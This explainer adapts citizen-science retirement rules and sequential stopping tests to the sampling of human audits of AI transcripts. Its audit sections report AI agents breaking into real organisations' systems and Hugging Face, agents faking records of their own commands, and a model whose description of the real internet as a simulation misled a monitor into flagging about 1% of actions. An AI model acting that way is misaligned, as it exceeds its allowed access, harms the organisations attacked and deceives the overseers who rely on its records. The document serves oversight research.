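# Citizen-science retirement rules as a sampling protocol for human audits of AI model outputs

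## What is a retirement rule, and how could it apply to model transcripts?

A retirement rule is the condition under which a review project stops showing an item to more people. The term comes from Zooniverse, an online platform where volunteers sort collections of research data, such as galaxy images and wildlife photographs, that are too big for research teams to go through alone. Several volunteers judge each item, and the platform retires it once further judgements would add little.

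AI developers also have a sorting problem, because they keep far more records of what their models did than their staff can read, and a handful may contain dangerous behaviour. A retirement rule could make an audit cheaper by sparing reviewers from rereading plainly harmless records. It could also remove a dangerous record from review because its first few readers missed the problem.

Zooniverse grew out of Galaxy Zoo, a project that began in 2007 to classify galaxies by shape. The wider platform followed in 2009, and in 2015 it added a tool for research teams to build their own projects (Zooniverse, 2026). The University of Minnesota (2026), which runs the platform with the Adler Planetarium in Chicago and the University of Oxford, announced in June 2026 that volunteers had made their billionth classification. More than three million people have taken part in hundreds of projects, and their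 work has contributed to over 600 peer-reviewed papers.

### How an item retires

In Zooniverse's *Glossary*, the item under review is a "subject", which may be an image, graph, recording or video. A "classification" is everything one volunteer records about a subject. A plainer word for this is a "read", meaning one person's independent judgement of one item.

Wildlife photographs are a simple case. An automatic camera in a forest takes a picture whenever something moves, and often only grass has moved. The camera-trap project Eyes on the Wild therefore planned a first step in which volunteers only say whether a photo shows an animal. Most photos of only vehicles, people or plants would retire at that step, and only the wildlife photos would go on to the volunteers who identify the animals, according to the project's *Where did the vegetation go?* (2020).

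Suppose the rule for this first step is five matching answers (an invented figure). The first volunteer sees grass and answers "no animal". The photo goes back into the pool, a second volunteer agrees, and so on until the fifth "no animal", when the software retires the photo as empty. The consensus, or level of agreement the rule requires, is five out of five. If the third volunteer spots a deer at the edge of the frame, the photo stays in circulation, but if all five miss the deer, the software retires the photo and nobody looks at it again.

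Some retirement rules ignore agreement. Panoptes, the main Zooniverse software, has only a simple threshold on the number of reads per item, according to Zooniverse's *The Platform*, and a separate service called Caesar handles any rule that a project designs for itself. Under a plain threshold of ten, an obvious photo of grass gets ten reads, the same as a puzzling one. A consensus rule saves reads because the number depends on the answers so far. Zooniverse tells volunteers who land on a retired item that "further classification would not be useful". This is nearly always true for a photo of grass, but a safety audit also needs it to be true of the rare item that matters.

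### How people audit model transcripts in 2026

A transcript is the full record of a conversation with a model or of a run by an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task on its own. It contains the instructions, the model's replies, the commands it ran and their output, and often the model's written reasoning. In a human audit, people read transcripts to find out whether and how often the model behaved unsafely. In practice, software does most of the reviewing and people read a small sample.

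Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure for analysing transcripts in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. The lead authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, and their co-authors include staff of its US counterpart and of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection. Reviewers first read a sample, chosen at random or for a reason, such as a hard task that the model finished suspiciously fast. They then build a scanner, an automatic check that searches for phrases or has a language model grade each transcript, and compare its results with human labels.

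Scanners miss cases, as Dubois and colleagues show in a worked example that draws on 1,247 transcripts of hacking exercises. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" failed to find models that had refused the task in other words. They advise reviewers to check some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, since any missed cases will be among them. They also say that one careful reader is enough for a matter of fact, such as whether a command succeeded, but that a judgement such as harmfulness needs several readers because they will often disagree. This sets the number of readers by the type of question before anyone opens a transcript, whereas a consensus rule would let the number vary from one transcript to the next.

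Two Anthropic investigations from the summer of 2026 show the volumes involved. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs of Claude models, which found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. By the time Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, it had found a fourth incident and extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic does not state how many transcripts people read. Its researchers read flagged outputs from the classifiers they used to analyse the incidents, but could not check every output by hand.

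The second investigation concerned agents run by OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search the whole set twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, and rate what it found from 1 to 5. The three investigators read "selected chunks of many transcripts", mostly passages the AI had flagged, and they don't say how many either. They list their reliance on the AI as a limitation. They took a while to notice some of its errors, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

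So we don't know how much people read in either case, but in Anthropic's it can only have been a tiny fraction of the whole, partly because the transcripts are so long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and one transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions. A volunteer can judge a photo of grass in seconds, but carefully reading a transcript like that might take days. Each read avoided by a retirement rule would therefore save far more time than on Zooniverse. Readers would also be more likely to skim and miss things.

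### How many to open, and how many reads to give each

Anyone who plans an audit has to decide how many transcripts to open and how many times to have each one read. The total work is roughly the product of the two numbers. A team with capacity for 10,000 reads could open 10,000 transcripts once or 2,000 transcripts five times. A retirement rule controls only the number of reads per transcript, though the reads it saves could be used to open more transcripts.

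Anthropic's investigation went wrong in both places. Its first search for runs with internet access missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so rereading the original 141,006 runs would not have found it. Anthropic later tested a monitor, a model that checks transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted that description. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second reader might have helped here, provided they did not accept the same description.

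Research teams on Zooniverse rarely have to make the first decision, since they normally want answers for everything they have uploaded, but an auditor with hundreds of millions of transcripts has to make it every time.

### Prevalence, sensitivity and a running example

A failure is a transcript that contains the unsafe behaviour the auditor is looking for, and prevalence is the share of transcripts that are failures. Prevalence varies widely between audits. In Anthropic's first review, 6 runs out of 141,006 were part of an incident, or about 1 in 23,500. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, around 7% of their set, in which agents had faked the record of their own commands. Prevalence also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after studying the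 same transcripts more closely, it judged that the models had been misaligned.

Sensitivity is the chance that one reader flags a transcript that contains a failure. It depends on the failure as much as on the reader, because some failures are obvious and others take up two lines in the middle of a long log. The false alarm rate is the chance that one reader flags a clean transcript.

Suppose an audit covers 100,000 transcripts and 10 of them contain failures, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Five of the failures are conspicuous, and a reader has a 90% chance of noticing each one. The other five are subtle, and the chance is 30%. Readers also flag 2% of the clean transcripts by mistake. They work independently, so one reader's miss does not make the next reader more likely to miss the same failure. If one person reads each transcript once, the expected result is as follows.

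| Type of transcript | Number | Chance that a reader flags it | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous failure | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Subtle failure | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Clean | 99,990 | 2% | about 2,000 |

The 100,000 reads turn up six of the ten failures on average, along with about 2,000 false alarms. The team escalates the flagged transcripts to an expert, who decides which are real failures. If the retirement rule requires only one clean read, the roughly 98,000 unflagged transcripts now retire and form the cleared pile, which still contains about four failures, most of them subtle. If the rule requires two clean reads, the team has to read those 98,000 again, which would turn up another 1.5 failures on average and add nearly 2,000 false alarms.

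A team with a smaller budget might be able to open only 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts. If it picked them at random, it would have about a 90% chance of opening none of the ten failures, and in that case rereading the sample would not find any.

These rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The prevalence is more than twice what Anthropic found in its first review, so the auditor's task is easier in that respect. Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Reasoning that persuades a monitor that the internet is a simulation could also persuade several people, and extra reads would then find less than the example suggests.

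### Volunteers judging a model's explanations

The nearest known case of a retirement rule applied to model outputs is *AI on Trial*, an unofficial Zooniverse project in astronomy that a research team built with the platform's tools. Volunteers are asked to look at three images of the same patch of sky (a new one, an older reference and the difference between them) and then read a language model's explanation of what they show. They judge whether the explanation fits the images, and whether the "interest" score the model assigned fits its explanation, even if that explanation is wrong.

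The University of Oxford (2025) reported a similar study in which Google's Gemini model explained and scored image sets of this type, and a panel of 12 professional astronomers rated the explanations as highly coherent and useful.

*AI on Trial* differs considerably from a safety audit with consensus retirement. Its volunteers would judge whether each explanation is good, while an auditor searches a large collection for a few bad items. The project had also produced no data by June 2026, when its statistics page described it as not launched, with none of its 200 items retired. The page gives a fixed retirement limit of 15, so all 200 explanations would get 15 reads each, or 3,000 in total, even those on which the first several volunteers agreed.

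## How do Zooniverse projects decide that an item has been seen enough?

The simplest retirement rule is a fixed number of reads, such as the 15 that *AI on Trial* plans to collect for every explanation. Disk Detective, where volunteers look for stars with a disc of dust around them, has the same limit, and 34,769 of its 36,565 items have been retired, according to Zooniverse's *Disk Detective Statistics*. Active Asteroids, which searches for asteroids with comet-like tails, also uses 15. Its software picks images at random and retires each one after 15 different people have answered yes or no. The researchers keep only the first 15 answers if extras come in, according to *The Active Asteroids Citizen Science Program* (2024).

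A fixed number of reads is easy to plan for, but an item can reach it without any agreement. *Radio Galaxy Zoo Data Release 1* (2024) describes a project that classifies sources of radio waves in the sky. It reports that when the first volunteers disagree about an image, later ones generally disagree too, so more reads would not settle it. The project first collected 20 reads for every image. After about 750,000 reads, the researchers found that reads beyond the fifth added little or nothing for the simplest images, those with a single radio component. In June 2014 they cut the limit to 5 for these images and kept it at 20 for the rest, so the limit depended on the type of image but still not on volunteers' answers.

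### Early exits

In 2015 the Disk Detective team began to use readers' answers, as well as the number of reads, to decide when to retire an item. It checked whether shorter rules would have changed the final classification of items that already had 15 reads. For two common kinds of reject, images with several objects and images of an object that isn't round, the first five reads gave the same result as all 15. *Follow-up Imaging of Disk Candidates from the Disk Detective Citizen Science Project* (2018) explains that from July the project therefore retired an item once four of its first five readers gave the same one of these two descriptions. Almost 45% of items fell into these categories.

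An audit team could run the same test by having many people read each transcript in a sample, then applying rules that stop after fewer reads to the recorded results. But the test only shows whether the first few readers agree with the larger group, so it would not reveal a failure that all 15 readers missed.

Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife project in Tanzania, has a fuller set of exits. Its 225 automatic cameras produced 1.2 million image sets by 2013, each with one to three photos taken within about a second. Volunteers found animals in only 322,653 of them, or about 27%. They choose from 48 species and species groups, or click "nothing here". As Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, explain, an image set retires as soon as it meets one of four conditions:

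- The first 5 reads are all "nothing here".
- It has 10 "nothing here" reads in total, in any order.
- It has 10 reads that name the same species or combination of species, in any order.
- It has 25 reads that report an animal of any kind, whether or not they agree.

If one of the first five volunteers reports a zebra, the image set can no longer retire under the first condition and needs at least 11 reads to retire as empty. The fourth condition covers image sets in which volunteers keep seeing an animal but never agree on what it is. These retire without a consensus, and Swanson and colleagues use the amount of disagreement to measure how far to trust the answer. They left out an "I don't know" button because volunteers had overused it in an earlier test and it gave no information about the species.

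The Milky Way Project, which shows volunteers images of our galaxy, had a looser rule for retiring blank images. When a volunteer asked *Is there a target number of classifications per image*, one of the project's scientists replied that there was no fixed number. If more than five of the first ten people called an image blank, the project retired it. Otherwise, the project kept showing it until it had 50 classifications. An image could be retired as blank when four out of ten people had seen something in it. Under the Serengeti rule, the same ten answers would keep it in circulation.

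Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe a phone-app task that asked volunteers whether an image contained a gravitational lens. A gravitational lens is a galaxy or group of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or several copies. Each image was retired after ten answers, or after six if all six were "no".

In all three of these projects, it takes fewer reads to retire an item as "nothing here" than as a positive finding (5 against 10, 10 against 50, and 6 against 10). But *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* gives an example of a camera-trap rule that needs five reads either way. In a Kenyan project described in *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, animal photos needed at least 12 reads, while a photo retired as soon as one volunteer classified it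 as "human". So the items that retire early are the ones the researchers don't want to study, usually the empty ones. The Milky Way Project's scientist said they did this to leave more reads for the interesting images.

A safety audit has the opposite priority, because its most serious error is a mistaken "nothing here". *Kilonova Seekers* (2024) describes a rule for avoiding false alerts in a project that looks for new flashes of light in the sky. The project alerts astronomers only when at least 80% of volunteers agree and at least eight have voted for the winning answer, because a run of early votes could otherwise lock in a wrong one. A run of early "nothing here" answers can also lock in a wrong result, and the Serengeti rule needs only five of them to retire an image.

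### How Caesar turns reads into a decision

Caesar, the Zooniverse service that handles custom rules, receives a copy of every read as it comes in and processes it in four steps. The slides *Introducing Caesar* illustrate these steps with a project on light curves, which are graphs of a star's brightness over time. The goal is to retire any light curve that three volunteers have called "Junk".

1. An extractor picks out the relevant part of the read. The full record also contains details such as the start time and the size of the volunteer's screen, and here only the answer to the first question matters.
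2. A reducer combines the answers that different volunteers gave about the same light curve. In this case it counts the "Junk" votes.
3. A rule checks the result against a condition, which is true if there are three or more "Junk" votes.
4. An effect is the action that follows when the condition is true. Here Caesar retires the light curve.

This rule counts only "Junk" votes, so three of them would retire a light curve even if ten other people had called it interesting, unless another rule had retired it first. A project can avoid this by also requiring a level of agreement. Living with Machines, a project on 19th-century newspapers, did this after noticing that images were retiring before most volunteers agreed on them. Its published condition, in *Working with Zooniverse's Caesar system for crowdsourcing workflows*, requires at least four reads, with at least 75% of them giving the same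 answer.

Besides retiring an item, Caesar can move it into another set, so that a quick first question decides which items go on to a slower second question, as Zooniverse's *Use Caesar for more efficient data processing* describes. Caesar also records whether an item retired as blank, by consensus or for some other reason. An auditor would want that record to recheck the transcripts that retired as clean.

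Zooniverse's technical documentation gives an example close to what an audit would do. A separate program calculates the probability that each item is a target and sends it to Caesar. An item retires after more than five reads if its probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If it is still between those values after more than ten reads, it goes into a set that only expert volunteers see. The experts also get some ordinary items, so that they don't spend all their time on hard ones.

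### SWAP: weighting volunteers by their record

Counting rules treat all volunteers as equally reliable. The Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP), the source of the likelihoods in that example, gives more weight to volunteers who have done well on images with known answers. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first project to use it. The team cut a telescope survey into about 430,000 images, which around 37,000 volunteers searched for gravitational lenses over eight months. The team expected to find roughly 100 lenses, a prevalence it rounded to 2×10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the prevalence in the running example.

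The team tested volunteers by mixing in planted images with known answers. Some were survey images with a simulated lens added, and the rest were images that experts had checked and found to contain no lens. Volunteers knew that some images were planted but learned which ones only after answering, when a message told them whether they were right. To get credit for a simulated lens, they had to click on it. About two in five images were planted at first, and this share fell to a minimum of one in ten as a volunteer gained experience, which the team kept in place so that people would stay alert.

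Planting simulated lenses makes lenses seem far more common than they are. Volunteers saw about nine simulated lenses in their first 60 images, so the site displayed the current rate of planted lenses and kept reminding volunteers that real ones are rare.

The software keeps a small table for each volunteer, called a confusion matrix. For someone who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image, it looks like this:

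| Volunteer's answer | Image has a lens | Image has no lens |
|---|---|---|
| "Lens" | 90% | 10% |
| "No lens" | 10% | 90% |

The top row contains the volunteer's sensitivity and false alarm rate. To estimate these figures, the software takes the number of planted images of one kind that the volunteer has got right, adds 1, and divides by the number seen plus 2. A newcomer therefore starts at 1/2 on both kinds, which is no better than chance, so their answers have no effect yet. Two right out of two gives 3/4, and eight out of eight gives 9/10. A volunteer who was always wrong would be as useful as one who was always right, since the software would reverse their answers.

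Each image starts with a 2×10⁻⁴ probability of containing a lens. After every read, the software updates this with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The result is the posterior, the probability that the image contains a lens given its reads so far, and it becomes the starting point for the next read. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that there is a lens divided by the probability that there isn't:

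new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if there is a lens ÷ chance of this answer if there is none)

When a volunteer who is right 90% of the time answers "no lens", the odds of a lens are multiplied by 10% ÷ 90%, so they fall to a ninth. The probability drops from 0.02% to about 0.002%. If the same volunteer answers "lens", the odds rise ninefold, but the probability is still only 0.18%.

Marshall and colleagues rejected and retired an image when its posterior fell below 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million, and counted it as detected when its posterior rose above 0.95. Rejection requires the odds to fall from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10 million, a factor of 2,000, while detection requires them to rise by a factor of about 95,000. The table shows how many unanimous reads it takes to reach each threshold, calculated from the project's settings rather than taken from its results.

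| Volunteers are right | Change in odds per read | "No lens" reads to reject | "Lens" reads to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 9 times | 4 | 6 |
| 75% of the time | 3 times | 7 | 11 |

Three "no lens" reads from the 90% volunteers lower the odds by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which is not enough, so a fourth is needed, which brings the factor to 6,561. Six reads from the 75% volunteers also give 729, so they need a seventh, which gives 2,187. A dissenting read matters less here than in Snapshot Serengeti. One "lens" read cancels one "no lens" read from an equally good volunteer, so with one dissent, rejection by the 90% volunteers would take six reads instead of four.

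Images typically took around 10 classifications to reach a threshold. Many volunteers classified only a few images, so their estimated accuracy stayed close to 50% and their answers barely changed the odds. By the team's measure, 375 people, or 1% of the volunteers, supplied 90% of the information.

Weighting volunteers by accuracy improved the results. When the team repeated the analysis with every volunteer's accuracy fixed at 75%, which amounts to simple voting, it detected less than 80% of the simulated lenses at any threshold. With individually measured accuracy, it detected around 90%, with very few false positives.

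### Why the rejection threshold is so low

A threshold of 1 in 10 million makes sense because lenses are so rare that every image starts out as a probable reject. The 0.1 threshold in Zooniverse's example would be useless here, because all 430,000 images are below it before anyone has looked at them. Even with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, half the starting probability, a single "no lens" from a volunteer who is right 75% of the time would retire an image. The rejection threshold has to be far below the prevalence for volunteers' classifications to make any real difference.

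If the posteriors were accurate, retiring 430,000 images at a lens probability of 1 in 10 million would lose about 0.04 lenses. The real risk was higher, since some of the simulated lenses fell below the threshold. SWAP treats a volunteer as equally likely to spot any lens, however faint, and the team had removed simulated lenses that looked hard to find. Volunteers could also read each other's comments on an image before answering, so their answers were not always independent.

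In the running example, the number of clean reads needed to retire a transcript depends on which failures the auditor plants. If the auditor plants only obvious failures, which readers notice 90% of the time, and uses SWAP's factor of 2,000, the software would retire a transcript after four clean reads. But a transcript with a subtle failure, which each reader misses 70% of the time, has a 24% chance of getting four clean reads (0.7 to the fourth power). If the auditor planted only subtle failures, the software would require 23 clean reads, which few teams could manage.

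### A second stage without retirement

When an image reached the detection threshold, the software stopped updating its probability but left the image on the site so that more people could see it. In this first stage, the software therefore retired only the images that volunteers had rejected.

The 3,381 images that passed the detection threshold went on to a second stage, where the team wanted volunteers to be more critical. It chose fainter simulated lenses and planted images without lenses that volunteers had mistaken for lenses in the first stage. It also made new images appear more slowly and turned the background bright orange to show that the task had changed. The team retired no images during this stage, which lasted about four weeks. The set was small enough to keep collecting classifications for every image.

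The first stage needed faster decisions, so the team ran SWAP every night, as *Space Warps II* (2015) describes. But the software weighted each read using only the volunteer's record so far, and a newcomer's great skill at spotting lenses might become clear only later. Marshall and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis every day or week with everyone's full record, which could bring back images that had been retired too early. Auditors could do the same with cleared transcripts if they recorded every read and who made it.

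### Later versions

Other projects have used SWAP's weights with different stopping rules, or with none. The supernova search in *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) set no thresholds and required at least seven reads for each candidate. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018) applied SWAP to Galaxy Zoo 2 and let galaxies retire as either visibly featured or featureless.

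Space Warps has changed its settings for the Euclid space telescope. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, describe a search in which neural networks first sorted 68 million objects and selected most of the images that volunteers saw. Each image started with a score of 5×10⁻⁴ and retired if that score fell below 10⁻⁵ after at least six reads, or after 25 reads whatever its score. The odds had to fall only 50-fold, which would take two "no lens" reads from volunteers who are right 90% of the time, or four from those right 75% of the time. The six-read minimum therefore largely replaces the very low threshold used in 2015 as the way to ensure that several volunteers see an image before it retires.

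Holloway and colleagues treat these numbers as scores rather than probabilities, because they are based on how volunteers performed on simulated lenses. Images that scored above 0.01 went on to a second task, in which ten volunteers graded each as a definite, probable or possible lens, or as not a lens. The highest-scoring images went straight to experts. The experts also received the images that the neural networks had rated most highly, so a clear lens could reach them even if the volunteers rejected it.

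*Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested the grading task on images that experts had already graded. Volunteers settled on "non-lens" faster than on any other grade. After six yes-or-no classifications and five graded ones, the posterior probability of "non-lens" was 97% for a typical image of that grade. The intermediate grades took much longer, partly because the experts disagreed about them too. This supports retiring images quickly when they contain no lens, but it does not show that a faint lens would stay in circulation long enough for someone to notice it.

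Galaxy Zoo has also let a model retire images. Pearson and colleagues used Zoobot, a neural network trained on earlier volunteers' answers, to predict how people would classify each galaxy. If Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than 20% of volunteers would report a disc or other features, the project stopped showing them the galaxy. The team retrained Zoobot every week with the latest answers, and a galaxy could return if the prediction changed. Even so, the project retired 528 galaxies before any volunteer had seen them, so the only evidence that they were featureless was Zoobot's prediction. Similarly, when a scanner clears transcripts that nobody has read, an auditor's only evidence that they are clean is the scanner's result.

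## How much reading does early stopping save?

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory of early stopping in the 1940s for quality control in factories. An inspector who tests a batch of goods one item at a time can often tell after a few items whether the batch is good or bad, so a fixed number of tests wastes effort. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes an alternative, the sequential probability ratio test.

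The inspector first sets a limit on each kind of error, such as a 5% chance of passing a bad batch and a 5% chance of rejecting a good one. The inspector then divides the probability of the results so far if the batch is bad by their probability if it is good, and updates this ratio after each observation, as SWAP updates its odds. Testing stops when the ratio leaves a range that depends on the error limits, which is 1/19 to 19 if both limits are 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

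### Stopping at a lead of three

Suppose readers sort items into two equally common kinds, and every reader is right 85% of the time. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.67. As in SWAP, opposite votes from equally good readers cancel out, so a count of 4 to 1 is as strong as 3 to 0. Wald's test then amounts to stopping when one answer leads by k votes. At a lead of three, the odds are 5.67³, or about 182 to 1, which means an error rate of 0.55%.

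Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.7 on average (0.85 minus 0.15), so reaching a lead of three takes an average of a little under 3 ÷ 0.7 votes, or about 4.2. A fixed majority vote needs nine reads per item to get the error rate that low, since seven would leave it at 1.2%. Stopping early therefore saves about 53% of the reading. Around 62% of items stop after three unanimous votes and another 24% after five, but about 2% need more than the nine reads used by the fixed majority vote.

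If p is the chance that a reader is right, the general formula is:

chance that the right answer wins = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this formula to plan a language model's solution to a puzzle that takes more than a million moves. They sampled answers for each move until one was k votes ahead, and the system finished without a mistake. They also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, partly because the formula assumes independent votes and some faults can affect several answers at once.

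The formula also requires readers to be right more than half the time. In the running example, a single reader has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle failure, but under the lead-of-three rule "failure" would win only 7% of the time. Extra votes make the result worse because most of them are wrong.

*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving for evidence that arrives as a continuous noisy signal, a standard approximation for long series of observations. When the two error limits are equal, Wald's test saves an average of between 36% and 75% of the fixed sample. The saving is 51% at an error rate of 5% and 58% at 1%, but reaches 70% only at about 1 in 5 million.

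A safety auditor would set a much stricter limit on misses than on false alarms. Doerks and colleagues found that very small, unequal limits can nearly eliminate the saving for the kind of item that takes longer to settle. If an auditor accepts 5% false alarms but only 0.1% misses, their formulas give a saving of about 73% on failures and 43% on clean transcripts. Nearly all transcripts are clean, so the audit's budget depends almost entirely on the 43% figure.

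### Replaying Galaxy Zoo 2

*Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* replayed old volunteer votes to see how many SWAP would have needed. The votes came from Galaxy Zoo 2, which had no rule for stopping early and collected a median of 44 reads per galaxy for 285,962 galaxies. The replay used only the project's first question, whether a galaxy is smooth and rounded with no sign of a disc, and counted every answer other than "smooth" as "featured".

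SWAP needs a record of each volunteer's accuracy, but Galaxy Zoo 2 had not tested its volunteers. The team asked 15 professional astronomers to label 3,496 of the galaxies and kept only the volunteers who had classified at least one of them. It processed the volunteers' answers for those galaxies first, so SWAP had some record for everyone before it counted their other votes. Each galaxy started with a 0.5 probability of being featured. SWAP retired a galaxy as featured when this probability rose above 0.99, or as smooth when it fell below 0.004.

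With 92 days of votes, the replay retired 226,124 galaxies. Only about 48,000 had reached 30 votes by then, the team's threshold for a finished galaxy in the original project. SWAP's label matched the majority of the original votes for 95.7% of the galaxies it retired.

This nearly fivefold speed-up is partly due to how many votes the original project collected. It needed enough votes to cover the more detailed questions that volunteers answered after reporting features. For a fairer comparison, the team worked out how well a fixed vote limit would have done on the first question alone.

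| Rule | Reads per galaxy | Agreement with the original label |
|---|---|---|
| SWAP | about 10 on average | 95.7% |
| Fixed limit | 10 | below 90% |
| Fixed limit | 35 | about 95% |

In this comparison, SWAP needed about 30% of the reads. *Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) describes the same experiment as a sevenfold reduction in effort, in a passage comparing SWAP with the 40 reads per galaxy that the original project required. A project can make early stopping look better by comparing it with an unnecessarily high fixed limit.

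The saving was smaller in a study of paid annotators, who labelled two sets of images through a professional platform. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which repeat labels were likely to disagree with the majority and skipped them, cutting more than 35% of the repeats while keeping over 99.9% of the majority labels. This method is unsuitable for safety audits, because the one reader who disagrees may be the only one who noticed the failure.

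### Where the saving comes from

Some of SWAP's saving came from retiring easy galaxies early. After 92 days, about 19,000 galaxies that SWAP had started on were still in circulation. Typically, around 60% of the original volunteers had called these galaxies smooth. Some had used up their 30 to 40 votes, so SWAP could not have retired them without votes from new volunteers. Because the harder galaxies retired later, label quality fell over time. On day 20, 92% of the galaxies that SWAP had retired as featured had the same label in the original data, but by day 92 this had fallen to 86.7%.

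The rest of the saving came from giving more weight to good readers. With SWAP's weights, galaxies retired after a median of 9 votes in a replay of the real votes, compared with 30 in a simplified simulation where all volunteers were equally accurate. The simulated volunteers were right about 64% of the time, so each vote multiplied the odds by only 1.8, and one answer had to lead by about eight to ten votes before a galaxy retired. One vote from a reader who is right 85% of the time is worth about as much as a three-vote lead among these volunteers. Better readers could therefore save an audit as much work as a better stopping rule.

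The starting probability of 0.5 was also fairly close to the true share of featured galaxies, about 35%. When the team tried other values, 0.35 gave the best labels and 0.8 the worst. The number of galaxies retired hardly changed, but about 6% of those that retired in every run did not get the same label each time. In the running example, only 1 in 10,000 transcripts is a failure, so the same lead of three votes for "failure" would be much weaker evidence.

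### What early stopping costs

With fewer votes, chance has more influence on the label. More than two-thirds of the galaxies on which SWAP disagreed with the original label were close calls. Between 40% and 60% of the original volunteers had seen features in each of these, so the original label was partly due to chance too.

The software could also give good volunteers too much weight. Two votes from people rated 91% accurate are enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to above 0.99, and even highly rated volunteers sometimes disagreed with the astronomers. Half the volunteers had classified only one or two of the astronomers' galaxies, so their ratings were based on little evidence. The team suggested requiring a minimum number of reads as well as a probability threshold, and Space Warps later required both in its Euclid search.

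Agreement with the original votes doesn't make a label correct. The team also trained a simple machine-learning model on the galaxies SWAP had retired and let it retire others. This cut the number of reads from about 2.3 million to 937,000 for a slightly smaller set, but the share of featured galaxies labelled correctly fell from 99% to 94%. The model also labelled as featured 7,060 galaxies that most volunteers had called smooth. The team looked at several hundred of these and judged that the model was right about most of them.

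Low limits are also vulnerable to careless or malicious readers. On Zooniverse's data-processing forum, a contributor complained that some camera-trap projects retire a photo after as few as three "nothing there" votes, so one bad vote can be a third of the evidence. In the fish-spotting project *Where's Walleye?*, ten users supplied about 2,000 worthless reads, or 7% of the total. Some answered "nothing there" every time, while others ticked every species or answered at random. According to its Zooniverse statistics page, the project normally retires a video after 10 reads and a still image after 15, so a single bad vote matters far less.

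Junk reads would damage a fixed majority vote too. Suppose that, in the example with 85% accurate readers, 7% of reads come from people who always answer "nothing there". For items that do contain something, the error rate rises from 0.55% to 1.8% under the lead-of-three rule, and from 0.56% to 2.4% under a majority vote of nine reads. But with a fixed limit, researchers can delete the junk afterwards and still have several good reads, while deleting one vote from a photo that retired after three leaves only two.

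Putting the photo back into circulation may not help either. The forum contributor warned that Caesar may still count the deleted vote and retire the photo again after one more read, even if that volunteer reports an animal. The few photos that do return are behind all the others, and regular volunteers soon find they have already seen them. The contributor advised project owners to be prepared to lose some items.

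SWAP offers some protection, since it gives no weight to a volunteer who answers "nothing there" whatever the photo shows. But it can only detect this if the volunteer has seen enough planted photos, both with and without something there.

### Early stopping in debates between models

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applied Wald's test to debates in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. These debates usually run for a fixed number of rounds. In Morandi's version, a judge model scores the debaters' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round, and the test uses the scores to decide when to stop, up to a limit of eight rounds.

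In simulations, debates stopped after about 2.5 rounds on average instead of five, but Morandi had chosen the simulated scores to bring the number of rounds near a target. The more informative test used real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 school arithmetic problems (from the GSM8K benchmark) and 200 multiple-choice questions on many subjects (from MMLU). Morandi first used 40 other questions of each type to measure the judge's scores when the debaters' final answer was right and when it was wrong.

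| | Arithmetic problems | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement score, right answers | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average agreement score, wrong answers | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Model calls per question, five rounds | 15 | 15 |
| Model calls per question, early stopping | 4.1 | 32 |
| Accuracy, five rounds | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy, early stopping | 97.0% | 94.2% |

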